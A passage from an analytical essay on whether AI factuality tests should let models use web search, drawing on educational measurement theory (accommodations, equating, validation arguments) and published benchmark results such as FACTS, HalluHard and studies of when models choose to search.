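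But there are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over to models. One is that the physicians had limited time to search. Open-book physicians took an average of 110 seconds per question, versus 79 for the others. At that pace, a module of 60 questions takes about 110 minutes, close to the standard limit of two hours. Only 54% of survey respondents said they had enough time to look things up. The open-book physicians consulted UpToDate on 45% of the questions, while the models in Braintrust's test of news questions searched for 99% of their answers. A physician who has to limit searches still relies heavily on memory, but a model that can search every time may not need to.

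The questions were different too. A medical board typically describes a patient and asks what to do next, and no page in a reference work describes that exact patient. The physicians also searched one expert-written reference work rather than the whole web, so they didn't have to judge which sites to trust. To reproduce the physicians' result with a model, an evaluator would need questions that still require judgement after the facts are found. The FACTS question about the combined birth years of three boxers requires several searches, but then only addition.

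The physicians in the trial were volunteers, and nothing depended on their scores, so they may not have tried as hard as they would in a real exam. The ABIM Foundation funded the research, three of the four researchers worked for ABIM, and UpToDate's publisher stood to gain business if the board adopted open-book exams. Random assignment protects the comparison between groups from most of these problems, but they could still have biased the board's optimistic interpretation of the results.

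Steven Weinberger, of the American College of Physicians, raised a more basic objection in an editorial published with the trial. In Weinberger's view, it matters to patients whether the process finds and closes gaps in a physician's knowledge, not how well a question separates strong candidates from weak ones. The same objection could apply to factuality tests, where evaluators often choose the condition that spreads models' scores out most.

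Sometimes an exam is meant to test the ability to look things up. *Because Life Is Open Book* (Erlich, 2017) describes a family medicine final designed to assess whether medical students could find and apply medical evidence. The students had open access to the internet, and without it the exam could not have assessed what it was designed to assess.

### Three claims about a model

Researchers have recently begun to apply this reasoning to AI benchmarks. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start with the claim that someone wants to make, then ask how far it goes beyond what the test observed. The further it goes, the more evidence it needs. For example, solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is reasonable evidence that a system can solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, but poor evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert.

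People make at least three claims on the basis of factuality tests, and search has a different status under each:

| Claim | Status of search | Closest human parallel |
|---|---|---|
| "This model knows facts" | Irrelevant help that modifies the test | Reading a comprehension passage aloud |
| "This model admits ignorance" | A modification if the claim is about memory, but part of the construct if it is about the product | No close parallel |
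| "This product gives true answers" | Part of the construct if the product has search | An open-internet medical exam |

When a test is meant to show what facts a model knows, search supplies the knowledge being tested. GLM-5.2 answered about 28 times as many of Braintrust's questions correctly with search as without it, but it didn't know 28 times as many facts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly points out that when people score higher with AI's help, that doesn't show that their own ability has improved.

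Some tools would be accommodations under this claim. A model asked for the sum of three boxers' birth years might know all three but add them wrongly. A calculator would do the arithmetic without supplying any of the years. Likewise, if a question asks how old a living politician is, the evaluator can put today's date in the prompt, because the model can't learn it from training. A search engine might also help with the arithmetic and today's date, but it would supply the birth dates too.

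If a developer wants to know whether a model recognises the limits of its memory, search changes the test, because it removes most of the occasions for admitting ignorance. Suppose a model lacks the answers to 500 of 1,000 questions without search and to 40 with it, and abstains on half of those in each condition. The margin of error on its abstention rate is about 4 points without search and about 15 with it. The 40 questions are also unusual, because the model could not answer them from memory or by searching.

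Search can also change how often a model abstains rather than answering wrongly. In Google's FACTS results, Claude 4.5 Opus failed to answer about 69% of the closed-book questions correctly, and abstained on roughly a fifth of those. With search, it failed on about 27% and abstained on nearly two-thirds of those. GPT-4.1 changed little, abstaining on about 7% of its failures without search and 10% with it. The closed-book results alone would suggest that both models usually give a wrong answer instead of abstaining, but with search only GPT-4.1 does. The closed-book and search questions were different, so search may not fully explain the change, but the figures suggest that a model's tendency to abstain is not fixed.

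A user is more likely to want to know whether the product will admit that it couldn't find an answer. For that purpose, search is part of what the test measures, and the test should include questions that no search can answer. An evaluator could ask for the birth date of an invented painter, or for a real person's private phone number that no page lists at the time of the test. After searching and finding nothing reliable, the model should say so.

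When the claim is that a product gives true answers, whether search modifies the test depends on the product. If ChatGPT searches by default, testing it without search modifies the test and underrepresents the construct. Adding search to a law firm's software that lacks it would also modify the test. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish constructs, such as mathematical reasoning, from criteria, which an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on a particular textbook's questions. The claim about a product is closer to a criterion than the other claims are. The percentage of false answers that ChatGPT gave to a sample of last week's requests would be a criterion, at least for people who could agree on which answers were false. "Knows facts" is a construct, so that claim needs a longer argument.

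### Disagreements about meaning and disagreements about method

Many arguments about search in factuality tests are about which of these claims the score should support, even when they seem technical. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a framework from political science that separates the two kinds of argument. An evaluator first narrows a broad idea, such as factuality, to an explicit definition, and only then builds the test and collects the measurements. Whether factuality should include a model's use of search is a conceptual question for the definition stage, while whether to block sites with leaked answers is an operational question about building the test.

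Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go from a broad idea straight to a test without first defining the idea. This shuts out people who have a stake in the definition but can't read the code. A librarian or a patient might have a useful opinion on whether a chatbot's score should count wrong citations, but would have little to say about how to write the grader's prompt.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers papers up to 2024, so it misses the newest benchmarks,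 but the disagreement over what counts as a hallucination suggests definitions are still a problem.

Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the phenomenon and only the phenomenon. Supporters of closed-book tests could quote this recommendation and stress "only", while supporters of tool-enabled tests could quote it and stress "the phenomenon".

Their more practical advice is to test each unrelated skill separately. If a model scores low on a test that allows tools, an evaluator could give it the right web page and ask the question again. If the model now answers correctly, the problem was probably in the search, but if it still gets the answer wrong, it has trouble reading or reasoning about the page. This helps a developer know what to fix, though it doesn't settle what factuality means.

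*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) defends an older approach to validity over one that starts from the intended use of a score. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the older approach in 1955. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other things, and that a test is valid if its scores show those relations.

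For example, if closed-book scores reflect knowledge, they should rise with a model's size and fall as facts become rarer. Results from Wikipedia facts fit both predictions. Scores with search should depend more on whether a fact is easy to find online. A birth date that appears in one well-indexed encyclopedia might be easy to look up even if it is hard to remember. So under the older approach, search also counts as a change to a test of knowledge, regardless of how anyone plans to use the score.

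### Models have no disability, but they do have habits

The comparison with accommodations is flawed because accommodations are for particular people who face a barrier that others don't, while evaluators offer search to every model. The interaction hypothesis requires one group that faces the barrier and one that doesn't, and it isn't clear which models would belong in the first group.

If a test is meant to measure how many facts a model knows, search isn't an accommodation even for small models, because their limited storage is what the test should detect. A small model that never stored a birth date is like a pupil who never studied the subject, not one who can't see the exam paper. Giving search to all models is closer to what the College Board did when it let all students use calculators. The College Board changed the standard conditions and had to make sure the questions still measured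 something worthwhile.

Phillips's questions lead to the same answer for a test of knowledge. Search changes the skill the test measures and the meaning of the score. It helps nearly every model, and models can usually attempt the questions without it. The fifth question, about evidence of disability, has no counterpart for models. But Phillips wrote the questions for decisions about individual people, who have an interest in fair treatment. The chapter on fairness in *Educational Measurement* (2026), a standard handbook, lists equitable treatment and access to the construct among the views of fairness in the 2014 Standards. An evaluator doesn't owe a model this kind of fairness. The reason to remove an irrelevant barrier is to keep developers and buyers from drawing the wrong conclusion.

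Wallach and colleagues warn against simply applying tests designed for humans to AI systems. The same caution applies to results from studies of humans. The physicians' trial can't show that a factuality test still measures the same thing when a model can search, but its method of randomly varying the conditions on the same questions would work well for models.

The analogy does help show that taking search away can create a barrier of its own. Bridgeman, Harvey and Braswell found that students who routinely used calculators in classroom tests had a relative advantage when they could use them in the experiment, which means they were at a relative disadvantage without them. A developer can likewise train a model to search whenever someone asks for a date. In a closed-book test, that model might write a search request that no software answers, or advise the user to look up the date. SimpleQA's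 grader would mark that advice as not attempted, even if the model had stored the date.

When a test is meant to measure whether a model knows facts, this habit is an irrelevant barrier, and an evaluator can try to remove it with a true accommodation. The prompt could tell the model that it has no search tool and should answer from memory. Epoch AI's instruction to guess is a similar accommodation in a test of knowledge, but it would be a modification in a test of whether models admit ignorance.

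The interaction hypothesis now applies, because we can compare a model whose training relied heavily on search with one whose training didn't. Suppose the notice raises the first model's closed-book score from 40% to 52% and the second's from 45% to 46%. Then it has probably removed a barrier that only the first model faced, and without it the evaluator would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. If both models gained 12 points, the original prompt was probably unclear for both, and the evaluator should still add the notice for all models.

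If the notice doesn't help, the search-trained model may simply know less, or be worse at recalling what it knows. Similarly, Kuehn reported that 43% of the physicians surveyed would spend less time preparing for an open-book exam. If they then had to sit the exam without the book, they would deserve the lower mark, at least as a measure of knowledge. The passage test that Calderon and colleagues used could help distinguish missing facts from failed recall. A model that fails even that test probably has no hidden knowledge that a better prompt could bring out.

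## Can one score stand in for the other?

An evaluator who has only a model's closed-book score might hope to convert it into the score the model would get with search, and skip the second test. Testing organisations routinely convert scores. Each edition of the SAT has new questions, for example, and a statistical method called equating adjusts for differences in difficulty so that a university can treat a 600 from one edition like a 600 from another.

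### What makes two scores interchangeable

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, worked on a standard set of five requirements for equating. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a critique of their approach, lists them. In plain terms:

1. Both tests measure the same construct.
2. Both are equally reliable, so chance affects the two scores to the same degree.
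3. The conversion is symmetrical: converting a score to the other scale and back returns the original score.
4. Test takers have no reason to prefer one test to the other (equity).
5. The same conversion works for every group of test takers (population invariance).

In *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, a chapter of the handbook *Educational Measurement*, Moses (2025) adds that the two tests must be given under the same conditions, including instructions, timing and aids. Both tests should also be highly reliable, not just equally reliable. Moses says testers treat these requirements as goals, since real tests seldom meet them all perfectly.

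Closed-book and tool-enabled scores can't stand in for each other. Search is an aid, so allowing it changes the test conditions. The scores also differ in meaning because the closed-book test measures the model's memory, while the tool-enabled test measures how well a product with search answers questions.

Much smaller changes to a test have caused problems. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) describes what happened after testers changed how the main national test of American pupils measured reading. The 1986 results showed large losses among 9- and 17-year-olds. Researchers later found several very small effects. None could have caused the problem alone, but together they made a substantial difference.

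Tests that can't be equated can still be linked more loosely. Mislevy (1992), in *Linking Educational Assessments*, and Linn (1993), in *Linking Results of Distinct Assessments*, tried to bring order to the methods for doing this, and the Council's definitions draw on their work:

| Link | When testers can use it | What the result is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | Same blueprint, difficulty, reliability and conditions | Using either score in place of the other |
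| Calibration | Same framework, but different length or reliability | Putting scores on one scale, with care |
| Projection | The same test takers took both tests, which may measure different things | Predicting one score from the other |
| Moderation | Different tests and different test takers | Very general comparisons |

Calibration would work for linking scores on 500 SimpleQA questions to scores on all 4,326, because the shorter test measures the same thing less precisely, but it doesn't suit linking scores without search to scores with it, because those measure different things. Moderation can match the two sets of scores by their distributions, so third place without search would count the same as third place with search, even if different models came third.

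The remaining option is projection, which only has to predict one score from the other accurately enough to be useful. It doesn't require the tests to be comparable, so Mislevy's warning against believing that statistical methods can make all tests comparable doesn't rule it out.

### Fifteen models with two scores each

Google's FACTS suite has a closed-book score and a search score for each of 15 models, which is enough to check whether one can stand in for the other. The correlations below are newly calculated from the scores Cheng and colleagues published. A correlation of 1 means one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help predict the other.

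The rank correlation between the two scores, which uses only the order of the models, is about 0.23. In a random pair of the 15 models, the one with the higher closed-book score also has the higher search score 57% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance. With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from second to thirteenth, and GPT-5 mini rises from fourteenth to seventh.

The ordinary correlation, which reflects how far apart the scores are, is about 0.50. Much of that is due to Gemini 3 Pro, which came first on both tests. Without it, the ordinary correlation falls to about 0.27 and the rank correlation to 0.05. By comparison, when Virginia changed its school tests in 1997, the old and new mathematics tests had a correlation of 0.81 among 596 eighth-graders. The National Research Council considered even that a sign of substantive differences.

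An evaluator could convert closed-book scores by matching the two sets of scores on their average and spread, as the simplest kind of equating does, or by predicting one score from the other. If *x* is the closed-book score and *r* is the correlation, the formulas are:

matched search score = 69.5 + 0.35(*x* − 40.1)

predicted search score = 69.5 + 0.35*r*(*x* − 40.1)

Here 40.1 and 69.5 are the average scores without and with search, and 0.35 is the standard deviation of the scores with search (6.6 points) divided by that of the scores without it (19.2 points). Because *r* is 0.50, a predicted score is only half as far from the average search score as a matched score is. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.2% without search and 63.9% with it. From the first score, matching gives a search score of about 78%, and prediction gives 73.5%.

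Predictions based on the closed-book scores are typically off by about 6.0 points. Guessing the average for every model would give a typical error of 6.6 points, so the closed-book scores improve the predictions very little.

The prediction also depends on which score you start from. A closed-book score of 63.2% predicts 73.5% with search, but a score of 73.5% with search predicts only about 46% without it, because each prediction moves back towards the average.

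Matched scores are symmetrical, but they fail on equity because a model's result would depend on which test it took. If an evaluator accepted a matched score in place of a real search score, Google would want Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the closed-book test, where it would gain about 14 points, and Anthropic would want Claude 4.5 Opus to take the search test, where it would score 7 points higher.

The conversion also depends on which company's models the evaluator uses:

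| Company | Models | Average closed-book score | Average search score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3 | 56.8% | 69.2% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 40.7% | 68.9% |
| xAI | 2 | 37.2% | 71.3% |
| Anthropic | 4 | 28.3% | 69.8% |

The companies' averages are up to 28 points apart without search and less than 3 points apart with it, so a single conversion between the two scores may not work for every company. Testers check for this problem by fitting the conversion to each group separately and comparing the results in standard deviations. *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking* (von Davier and Liu, 2006) collects studies that do this for five testing programmes.

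If the slope stays at 0.35, a closed-book score of 40% converts to about 74% using Anthropic's averages and about 63% using Google's. These results differ from the conversion for all 15 models by roughly 0.65 and 0.9 standard deviations, respectively. In North Carolina, researchers who linked the state's mathematics test to the national one adjusted the link by only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. The Council took even these smaller adjustments as evidence that the link was unsuitable for predicting individual pupils' scores.

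With only 15 models, none of these figures is precise. If the models were a random sample, the 95% interval for the rank correlation would run from roughly −0.3 to 0.7, and dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro alone raises the correlation to 0.40. Cheng and colleagues also give two search scores for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 74.5% in their main table and 69.8% in a later one, but using the lower figure barely changes the rank correlation. Chance in the choice of questions accounts for only about 2% of the variance in the search scores, so it doesn't explain the weak relationship.

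A bigger problem is that the two parts of FACTS use different questions. Questions in the closed-book part need a single fact, while much of the search part requires combining several. A model could rank lower on the search part because it is bad at combining facts, not because it is bad at searching. Ruling this out requires testing the same models on the same prompts with and without search.

### The same prompts with and without browsing

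OpenAI did this for five models in the GPT-5 card. One of the three sets of prompts, FActScore, asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI published the error rates in two bar charts, one with its browsing tool off and one with it on. The card's comparison of o3 with gpt-5-thinking confirms which bars are o3's, because only one model's bars in each chart are more than five times as high as gpt-5-thinking's on all three sets.

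| Model | Wrong claims, browsing off | Wrong claims, browsing on | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% | 2.7 | 73% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.0% | 2.7 | 73% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% | 5.7 | 73% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% | 18.5 | 76% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% | 32.6 | 86% |

On these prompts, the closed-book rate is a fairly good guide to the rate with browsing on. The GPT-5 models have the lowest rates in both columns, and browsing removes about three-quarters of errors for four of the five models. For o4-mini, assuming the same reduction would give a rate of about 9.4% with browsing on, nearly twice the actual figure.

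The rule doesn't carry over to OpenAI's other prompts. On questions about specific people, places and things, browsing cut the models' error rates by 35% to 57%. On questions about broad concepts, it cut o3's rate only from 5.9% to 4.5%, and o4-mini's rate rose from 2.3% to 3.1%. Browsing probably improves biographies more because they contain so many dates and places that a model can look up. An evaluator would therefore need a separate conversion for each kind of prompt, and could work it out only by running the test with tools.

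All five models also come from OpenAI. The FACTS results suggest that a conversion that works for one company's models may not work for another's.

### Does search help weaker models more?

Browsing lowered o3's error rate by about seven times as many percentage points as gpt-5-thinking's, but it removed about the same share of each model's errors. Under the differential boost standard, an evaluator checks whether those who face a barrier gain more than others. The result here depends on whether the evaluator measures the gain in percentage points or as a share of errors.

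Both calculations are correct. Suppose search fixes three out of every four errors, whichever model makes them. The model with more errors will gain more points, even though search works equally well for both.

The result changes again if we measure accuracy instead of errors. With browsing, the share of o3's claims that weren't marked wrong rose from 75.8% to 94.3%, a relative gain of 24%, while gpt-5-thinking's rose from 96.3% to 99.0%, a relative gain of 3%. The result falls in between if we use odds, as the Texas reading experiment did. Browsing cut o3's odds of error by a factor of 5.3 and gpt-5-thinking's by 3.8.

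The drop in errors in percentage points is most useful to someone deciding whether to turn search on, because it shows how many errors search would prevent. In every 100 claims, search would prevent 18 or 19 errors for o3 and about 3 for gpt-5-thinking. The relative drop is more informative for a researcher who wants to know whether search has the same effect in both models.

If one model scores higher without search and another scores higher with it, the second must have gained more from search on any scale that keeps better scores above worse ones. o3 and o4-mini switch order this way on the biographies, but they are only 0.6 points apart with browsing on, which could easily be chance.

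### Two models that change places

HalluHard is a clearer case. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) designed the test to stay difficult for models with search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. The programming questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

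After the model answers an opening question, another model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, each based on the conversation so far. The tested model gives three answers per conversation, so errors in one answer can carry over into later ones. On research questions, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answers appeared again later in the conversation.

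Outside programming, the model has to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge extracts the claims, searches for the sources and reads them in full, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support it. In one example, a model cites the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The claim fails because the paper requires answers that don't change over time. In programming, the whole answer fails if it tells the user to install, import or call something that doesn't exist.

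Two postgraduate students checked the judge on more than 120 research claims. It agreed with them on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the decisions about content.

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the opening questions in each of the three areas with citations and checked up to five claims per answer. They ran all 200 programming questions. These are the hallucination rates, in percent, from lowest to highest average:

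| Model | Average | Programming | Legal cases | Medical guidelines | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 36.8 | 46.4 | 72.7 | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
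| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 31.7 | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8 | 41.2 | 46.9 | 83.8 | 87.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6 | 37.2 | 51.8 | 86.1 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.5 | 48.3 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 92.8 | 91.1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 75.8 | 67.8 | 56.4 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9 | 54.7 | 63.5 | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 76.8 | 74.6 | 55.7 | 88.1 | 88.6 |
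| GLM-4.7-thinking | 77.1 | 59.2 | 67.7 | 90.9 | 90.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 95.7 | 92.9 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 80.1 | 61.8 | 70.0 | 95.0 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 71.0 | 77.3 | 95.3 | 96.9 |

GPT-5.2-thinking's average is 6 points better than Claude Opus 4.5's without search, but 8 points worse with it. The order also reverses within each of the four areas, although the reversal on legal cases is small enough that it could be due to chance. In programming, Opus leads without search and GPT-5.2-thinking leads with it, so search doesn't favor Claude in every area.

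Search didn't help in two of the comparisons. With search, Opus's rate in programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on legal cases rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, though both rises could be due to chance. On legal cases, changing how much GPT-5.2 reasoned made more difference than search did. Its rate without search was 33.5% at the default reasoning setting and 25.7% at the highest, so two closed-book scores may not be interchangeable either.

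The results for research questions suggest that Opus gained its advantage by citing sources that more often supported its claims. Search reduced failures caused by wrong or invented references to nearly the same level for both models, 7.0% for Opus and 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. But the share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus and only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Fan and colleagues point out that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources and GPT more research papers, whose details are often in PDFs that the models couldn't open. Opus may therefore owe part of its lead to choosing sources that are easier to read, which might not be an advantage for a scientist who needs the original paper.

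These hallucination rates include true claims that the model attributes to the wrong source, so they are not the percentage of statements that are false. Without search, the model has to remember the references as well as the facts, and few people would rely on a model's memory for an exact legal citation. Some of the improvement with search comes from removing that unusual task.

Only two models took the test both with and without search. The judge couldn't open the links that Gemini's search returned, and the open-weight models had no built-in search. The results show that search can reverse a ranking, but two models are too few to show how often it does.

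### Models trained to hold few facts

Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about obscure artworks and research papers, some real and some invented. The models were more likely to abstain when the item was invented. The researchers suggest that traces of real but obscure items in a model's memory encourage it to guess. If they are right, a model with very few such traces might be more reliable when it has a source to read.

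In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained models that come close to this. They replaced most of the names of people, places and other entities in the training text with labels such as PERSON184. A model trained on this text can learn what an encyclopedia entry about a painter looks like, but it has little chance to learn Mohammed Racim's birth date. For comparison, they trained models of the same design on the original text.

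Their largest training run used 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It gave these results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Measure | Trained with names | Trained without most names |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on SQuAD reading questions, no passage supplied | 27.5% | 1.9% |
| Accuracy on SQuAD reading questions, passage supplied | 49.8% | 56.7% |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy when given a text | 10.4 points | 7.6 points |

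The last row measures calibration. If a model is 80% confident in a group of answers and gets 70% of them right, the gap for that group is 10 points. The model that nearly failed the closed-book test was more accurate and better calibrated when it had a text to read.

The pattern was similar when the models could decide whether to search Wikipedia. In a smaller training run, the model trained without most names searched on 56% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set based on real Google searches, compared with 41% for the ordinary model. It was also more accurate (44.9% vs. 38.2%) and gave fewer answers that its search results didn't support (13.2% vs. 21.5%). In a separate test that supplied search results automatically, it led by 8.4 points when the relevant passage was missing and by 3.3 points when it was there.

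Cohen and colleagues also replaced the names in the test questions, which makes the closed-book failure less surprising. A question about Racim's birth date would become one about a numbered person, which nobody could answer without a text. The low score therefore reflects the replaced names as well as what the model had stored.

The better results with a text are harder to dismiss. Cohen and colleagues also altered the training text in other ways, such as hiding random words or shuffling the names, and these gave only marginal improvements. But their models had at most 3 billion parameters, and they trained each one further on every benchmark before testing it. The experiment doesn't show whether a model the size of GPT-5 would benefit in the same way. If it did, a conversion based on ordinary models would predict poor results with search for the model that used its sources best.

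## Which test condition predicts errors in real use?

Closed-book scores are a poor guide to scores with search, so an evaluator of a product with search will probably have to run the tool-enabled test too. Even that test doesn't directly measure what most readers of the score want to know, which is how often the model will be wrong when somebody relies on it.

The testing theorist Michael Kane set out a way to check a claim like that in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990). He treats the interpretation of a score as an argument that leads from the score, through inferences and assumptions, to a conclusion or a decision. Testers should look for evidence on the assumptions most open to doubt. Kane warned that testers without such a guide tend to collect whatever evidence is most convenient.

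In its later form, the argument has four steps. For a factuality test, they are:

1. Scoring: the grader marks each answer correctly, for instance by accepting June 24, 1896 as Mohammed Racim's birth date.
2. Generalization: the score on these 1,000 questions, on this day, is close to the score on all the similar questions the evaluator could have asked.
3. Extrapolation: the score reflects how often the model is wrong about the things people ask it outside the test.
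4. Use: the error rate justifies a decision, such as letting a hospital's patients use the chatbot.

The conclusion fails if any step fails. Closed-book tests with short answers do well on the first two steps, scoring and generalization, because they are easy to grade and give stable results. Tool-enabled tests do worse on generalization because their results vary with the search engine and the date. Their supporters expect them to do better on extrapolation because they are closer to real use.

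*Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on simulations and other assessments, lists an authentic context among the evidence that scores extrapolate to real-world performance. But an authentic context is only a reason to expect that a score will predict it. People may drive differently in a realistic simulator because they know they can't hurt anyone, and an eye chart can show who will have trouble reading road signs without resembling a road. Finding out how well either test predicts driving requires comparing its results with what drivers do on the road.

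### How well models decide when to search

Many products let the model decide whether to search. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) tested how well GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 make this decision. The models could search up to twice per question, but the prompt did not encourage them to search.

The first set had 783 questions about facts settled before the models' training ended. Kale asked each question once with search off and once with search available. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 52.3% to 84.6%, and Haiku's from 41.4% to 74.7%.

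The second set had 288 questions whose answers had changed since training, such as who currently runs a particular company. The new answers aren't in a model's training data, so it should search every time. GPT-5-mini searched on 87.5% of these questions and Haiku on 91.0%. Across all 288 questions, GPT-5-mini answered 68.4% correctly and Haiku 60.8%.

Every answer GPT-5-mini and Haiku gave without searching was wrong. GPT-5-mini didn't search on 36 questions, which account for about 40% of its 91 errors. Haiku didn't search on 26, about 23% of its 113 errors. Forcing the models to search would have hidden the cause of these errors, and in a closed-book test nearly all their answers would have been wrong.

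On the first set, Haiku had the opposite problem and searched almost indiscriminately. Kale's tables imply that it searched on about 75% of the questions it had answered correctly from memory and about 79% of those it had got wrong. The tables aren't fully consistent, so these percentages are rough too. For GPT-5-mini, the number of questions that it got wrong from memory and searched on is higher than its accuracy allows.

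Unnecessary searches cost only about a cent each, but they can lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Haiku searched on 244 questions that it had answered correctly from memory, and got 26 of them (11%) wrong the second time. GPT-5-mini did so on 33 of 243 (14%). Kale describes these cases as very few, which is fair as a share of all the questions on which the models searched. Some may not be real errors, because Kale's grader accepted only answers that exactly matched a list of acceptable wordings.

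### Why averaging the two scores doesn't work

An evaluator who has both test scores and knows how often the product searches might try to combine them, but this can go wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. On these, it is wrong 2% of the time when answering from memory and 3% with search, because it occasionally relies on a bad page. On the 40 it doesn't know, it is wrong 60% of the time from memory and 8% with search.

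If the model searches on 30 of the 40 questions it doesn't know, and on nothing else, the expected number of errors is

60 × 0.02 + 30 × 0.08 + 10 × 0.60 = 9.6

The same calculation gives these results for other choices:

| Questions on which the model searches | Number of searches | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (the closed-book score) | 0 | 25.2% |
| 30 that it knows | 30 | 25.5% |
| 30 at random | 30 | 19.1% |
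| 30 that it doesn't know | 30 | 9.6% |
| All 40 that it doesn't know | 40 | 4.4% |
| All (the forced-search score) | 100 | 5.0% |

The evaluator sees that the product searches on 30% of questions and weights the two scores accordingly, which gives 0.7 × 25.2 + 0.3 × 5.0 = 19.1%. This is about double the true rate of 9.6%. The estimate would be right only if the model chose at random when to search. Three rows of the table have the same number of searches, but their error rates range from 9.6% to 25.5%.

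If *u* is the share of unknown questions on which the model searches and *k* is the share of known ones, the error rate in this example is

25.2 − 20.8*u* + 0.6*k*

Failing to search on an unknown question is therefore much more likely to cause an error than searching on a known one. That could change if search reduced accuracy as much as it did in Kale's test. With an 11% error rate on known questions after a search, a model that always searched would be wrong 9.8% of the time, slightly more often than the one that missed ten unknown questions.

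Neither test score reveals *u*. An evaluator has to measure it separately or find something that can stand in for it.

### Is abstaining a sign that a model will search?

The closed-book abstention rate, which is how often a model declines to answer when it can't search, is the obvious candidate for predicting errors in real use. A model that can tell when it doesn't know an answer has a reason to abstain in that test and to search when it has the tools.

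Kale's results offer some support. The models stated their confidence in each answer, and Kale used this to simulate a product that searches only when confidence without search is below a threshold. This was more accurate than searching on the same number of questions chosen at random. Accuracy peaked at a threshold well below the one that would send every question to the search engine. But a perfect rule, which searched only when searching would lead to the right answer, was more accurate still. So a model's confidence is a useful but incomplete guide to when it should search.

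But models don't necessarily act on this information. Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on most questions in Epoch AI's first closed-book run, yet in Kale's test it hardly distinguished between questions it knew and those it didn't when deciding whether to search. It failed to search on 9% of the questions it had no chance of answering from memory.

A model should also abstain and search at different levels of confidence. If it is 70% sure of an answer, a closed-book test that uses the net score rewards it for answering. But if it has a search tool that is right 92% of the time, it should search, unless the delay matters more than the risk of a mistake. A model could therefore make the best decision in both situations and still abstain much less often than it searches.

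Facts that have changed are a bigger problem for the proxy. A model might remember a company's former chief executive with high confidence, but it should still search if the question asks who "currently" holds the job. SimpleQA leaves out questions whose answers change, so its abstention rate can't show whether a model responds to that word.

Access to search can also make a model overconfident. In Kale's test, it widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 10 to 27 points for GPT-5-mini and from 14 to 26 points for Haiku. A model that is suitably cautious in a closed-book test may therefore be less cautious in a product with search.

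Closed-book abstention is therefore a weak proxy. Evaluators can easily estimate *u* directly by taking the questions a model fails closed-book, running it on them with the product's default settings, and measuring how often it searches. They should include questions about recent changes as well as obscure facts, because a model could be good at recognising one kind and bad at the other.

### A daily test on the news

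Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, ran a test that comes closer to real use. Each day from February 9 to 22, 2026, they collected articles from six BBC News services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash turned these into 150 multiple-choice questions a day, each with five options. One question was where the second round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia had taken place. Six models answered every question with their developers' search tools on, giving 12,600 answers.

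Gemini 3 Flash was right 95.6% of the time, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, was right 69.0% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash's narrow lead means little because it also wrote the questions.

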